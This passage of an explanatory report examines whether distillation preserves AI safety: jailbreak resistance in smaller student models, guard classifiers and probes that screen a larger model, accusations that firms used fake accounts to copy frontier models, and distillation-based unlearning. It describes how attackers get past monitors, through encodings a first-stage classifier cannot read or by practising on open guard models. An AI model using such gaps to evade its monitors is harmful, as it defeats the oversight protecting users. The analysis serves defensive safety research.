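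In that case, the models' limited ability reduced the harm more than any resistance did. This protection will shrink if distillation makes small models more capable faster than it makes them more resistant. A company that tests its economy model much less thoroughly than its flagship may be neglecting the model that attackers will choose.

To check the assumption, a developer could keep whole families of attacks out of the student's training, then run them on the teacher, the student, and the student as it was before distillation. If the teacher fails too, distillation didn't cause the failure. With 100 held-out attacks, a student with a 10% ASR would fail about ten times and one with a 1% ASR about once, so even a fairly small test could distinguish them. The attacks would have to differ in more than wording, because 100 rewordings of one template provide little more information than a single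 attack.

The choice of test has mattered in practice, since OpenAI's indirect injections and Gray Swan's ranked the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders.

### Small classifiers that screen a larger model

A company can also use smaller models to check a large model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's system, which starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. A language model uses the rules to generate many example prompts and answers. Anthropic then trains one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

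The output classifier checks an answer as the main model writes it and can stop the answer partway. The input classifier blocks harmful requests, including prompts designed to get an answer past the output classifier. Training these classifiers is distillation in the broad sense that Toner says is now common, in which one model's outputs become training data for another.

Anyone can download similar classifiers, known as guard models. Meta's first Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The Allen Institute for AI trained its WildGuard model, released in 2024, largely on labels from GPT-4. But attackers can download open guard models too, and practise on their own copy until they find something it misses.

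A classifier has an easier job than a chat model because it only has to recognise harmful text, not decide how to help someone without causing harm. A small model may well be capable of that. But the plan assumes that the classifier can recognise harm in every form the main model can read or write. It also assumes that the two models don't fail on the same attacks. The chance that an attack gets through is

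P(model complies) · P(classifier misses it, given that the model complies)

In the invented example, held-out attacks succeed against the student 10% of the time. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers overall. If its mistakes are unrelated to the student's, 0.5% of held-out attacks get past both models, but if it misses half of the harmful answers those attacks produce, 5% do. A developer who trains both models on data from the same teacher has some reason to fear the second case.

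The strongest published evidence for this approach comes from a newer version of Anthropic's system. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three main changes:

1. A classifier now reads each answer together with the conversation, because an answer can look harmless until someone reads the question.
2. Cheap classifiers check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to more expensive ones.
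3. Linear probes work alongside the separate classifiers.

The new system needs one-fortieth as much computation as a version that runs the full-conversation classifier on everything, and it refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This standard is demanding for attackers, since a jailbreak that worked on only seven questions would not count.

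Checking traffic in two stages saves money but limits how many harmful exchanges the system can catch. Suppose a cheap classifier checks every exchange at a cost of 1 unit each and sends the 1% it flags to an expensive classifier that costs 100 units per exchange. The average cost is then 1 + 0.01 · 100 = 2 units, instead of 100. But if the cheap classifier flags only 90% of harmful exchanges, the system can catch at most 90% of them, however good the expensive classifier is.

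The risk is greater if, as the UK AI Security Institute warns, the main model can process a language or encoding that its monitor can't. The institute gives no measurements, but Vicuna-7B's trouble with translated requests suggests that small models have such gaps. A first-stage classifier with the same weakness might let the exchange pass, so it would never reach the stronger classifier.

Probes could help here because they use the main model's internal activity. A probe trained in one language may therefore work in others that the main model handles well, as when Dong and colleagues' English-trained probe detected injections in Chinese. But Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes that detect harmful requests can fail badly on unfamiliar data. Combining probes with separate classifiers makes sense if the two tend to make different mistakes.

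The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and these drew out answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not show how well the newest classifiers work. Protection also varies by subject, because companies often design a monitor for one kind of misuse, such as biological weapons, and leave others less guarded.

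Better classifiers can't catch every harmful use, because some look the same as good ones. Anthropic describes a customer who used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. They also allowed most of the work in two toxin projects that could have led to either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biology abilities only to users it has vetted.

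A developer could test the assumption about language with the same harmful and harmless material in every language and encoding the main model can handle. Attackers can exploit any case where the main model understands the material but the classifier misses the harm. A second test should let people attack the whole system and adapt to its responses, because good results for each part separately are weak evidence that the two won't fail together.

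### Outsiders who copy frontier models

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that safeguards are often lost when someone copies a model's capabilities through distillation, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic argued that the resulting models were unlikely to keep Claude's protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. In September it made the stronger claim that these safeguards "do not transfer".

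The claim that distillation copies capabilities but not safety is partly true by definition. Classifiers, account bans and identity checks are outside the model, so training on its answers can't reproduce them. Whether a copy inherits Claude's own tendency to refuse should depend on which prompts the copiers used and what safety training they added.

The companies gave much better evidence of copying than of lost safeguards. Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies through IP addresses and other technical data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese companies of copying and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

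US agencies made similar accusations against six companies that month, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distilling a frontier model could help produce dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, but it gives no figures. The finding is also about what the copy can do. It doesn't show how the copy responds to a harmful request or an attack, and a model with dangerous abilities could still refuse to use them.

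There is reason to think the claim about refusals is often right. The copiers mostly wanted coding, reasoning and tool use, so their prompts would have produced few refusals to learn from. Such training can even weaken refusals that a student already has, as the earlier experiments with harmless data showed. Copiers can also choose which of a model's habits to keep. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

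A distilled model may not inherit the restrictions trained into its teacher. Semafor reports that one of DeepSeek's open models answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China, while a model distilled from it answered that there was. The restriction may have been lost in distillation, or the second model's developers may have trained it to answer differently.

The most direct evidence about an accused company's model is second-hand. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused fewer dangerous requests than comparable Western models. Some of the evaluators were affiliated with a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, one of Moonshot's accusers. The comparison also can't show that distillation caused the difference, because Moonshot may have done less safety training. Nor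 are the accused companies' models always easier to manipulate, as Kimi K2's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Arena showed.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. TechInformed found no public reply from any of the three companies Anthropic accused in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, Chen and Zhang reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

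China's commerce ministry did reply, calling the US claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. That is a fair description of the method. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that Nvidia's Nemotron models come largely from distilling Chinese open models. But common use of the method doesn't rebut the charge that companies used fake accounts to get around Anthropic's restrictions, and neither the ministry nor the companies addressed what distillation does to safeguards.

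Toner, an independent expert, finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks it is unclear how much this contributes to their progress. She explains that distillation can speed up parts of training but can't reproduce a whole model. If distillation contributes only a little, stopping it would not do much to prevent the spread of capable models with weak safeguards.

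According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), early results suggest that Anthropic's newer measures against copying leave distillers with 90% to 99% less data. Less data may limit what the copies can do, but it won't make them refuse more often.

A controlled experiment could test the claim about lost safeguards. Researchers would train one copy of an open model on a frontier model's answers to ordinary coding and reasoning questions, and a second copy on equally good answers to the same questions from people or a less guarded model. They would then compare both copies with the original on harmful requests and held-out attacks to see whether any of the frontier model's safety carries over. Finally, they could give both copies the same safety training to find out how much training a copier would need to restore the missing safeguards.

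### Distilling to leave knowledge behind

The last plan tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training the model to withhold it. If a model never learned how to make a weapon, a jailbreak can't extract the instructions. The plan can therefore work even if the model is easy to manipulate, as long as the knowledge has actually been removed.

Methods for "unlearning" often only hide knowledge. One of them, gradient difference, trains the model to do badly on unwanted text while still doing well on the rest, by minimising

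loss on text to keep − λ · loss on text to forget

where λ sets the balance between the two. Other methods make the model's predictions on unwanted text close to random or disrupt its internal activity there. The model may then seem ignorant, but a little further training can bring the knowledge back, because much of it is still stored in the parameters.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) adds a second step. After suppressing a skill in the original model, researchers train a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the suppressed model's outputs on the same data that trained the original. In one experiment, they started with a model that had learned both English and Korean and tried to keep only the English. In another, they tried to remove some arithmetic operations and keep others.

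The new student was much harder to retrain in the unwanted skill than the suppressed teacher, probably because a student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Suppression has removed most traces of the skill from those outputs, even if the teacher's parameters still contain it. Starting the student from random parameters probably helps too, since hidden traits tend to pass between models only when the models started from the same parameters.

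A student's failure to learn what its training data leaves out is a problem for the first plan but an advantage here.

This is good evidence that the method can work, but the experiments used small models and skills that are easy to separate. Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge, as Anthropic's toxin cases illustrate. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that leaving harmful material out of training can prevent dangerous abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective this is in practice. Removing a few subjects may also not be enough if, as Anthropic's experiments suggest, general reasoning copied from a frontier model can help produce dangerous abilities.

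The method also takes a lot of compute. The students in these experiments needed as many training steps as the original models did in pretraining. The researchers also proposed a version that uses less compute by starting from a partly randomised copy of the suppressed model, but it is somewhat less robust.

Removing knowledge is most attractive for open models. People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals and switch off any monitors, and the developer can't fix a weakness after release, as the UK AI Security Institute points out. Users can't restore missing knowledge as easily, although they can try to teach it to the model. But removing knowledge offers little protection against prompt injection or sycophancy. An email assistant, for example, has to know how to forward messages, and an attacker may need only that ability.

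The main test is to retrain the student on the removed knowledge and compare how much training it needs with how much a model that never saw the unwanted data needs. In a hypothetical case, the suppressed model recovers the skill in 50 training steps and the model that never saw the data needs 5,000. A student that needs 4,500 steps has lost nearly all of the skill, while one that needs 100 still has most of it in suppressed form. Testers should try several kinds of training data, since one may bring back a skill that another does not. They should also test the student with relevant documents or a search tool, because a capable model may be able to look up what it no longer knows.
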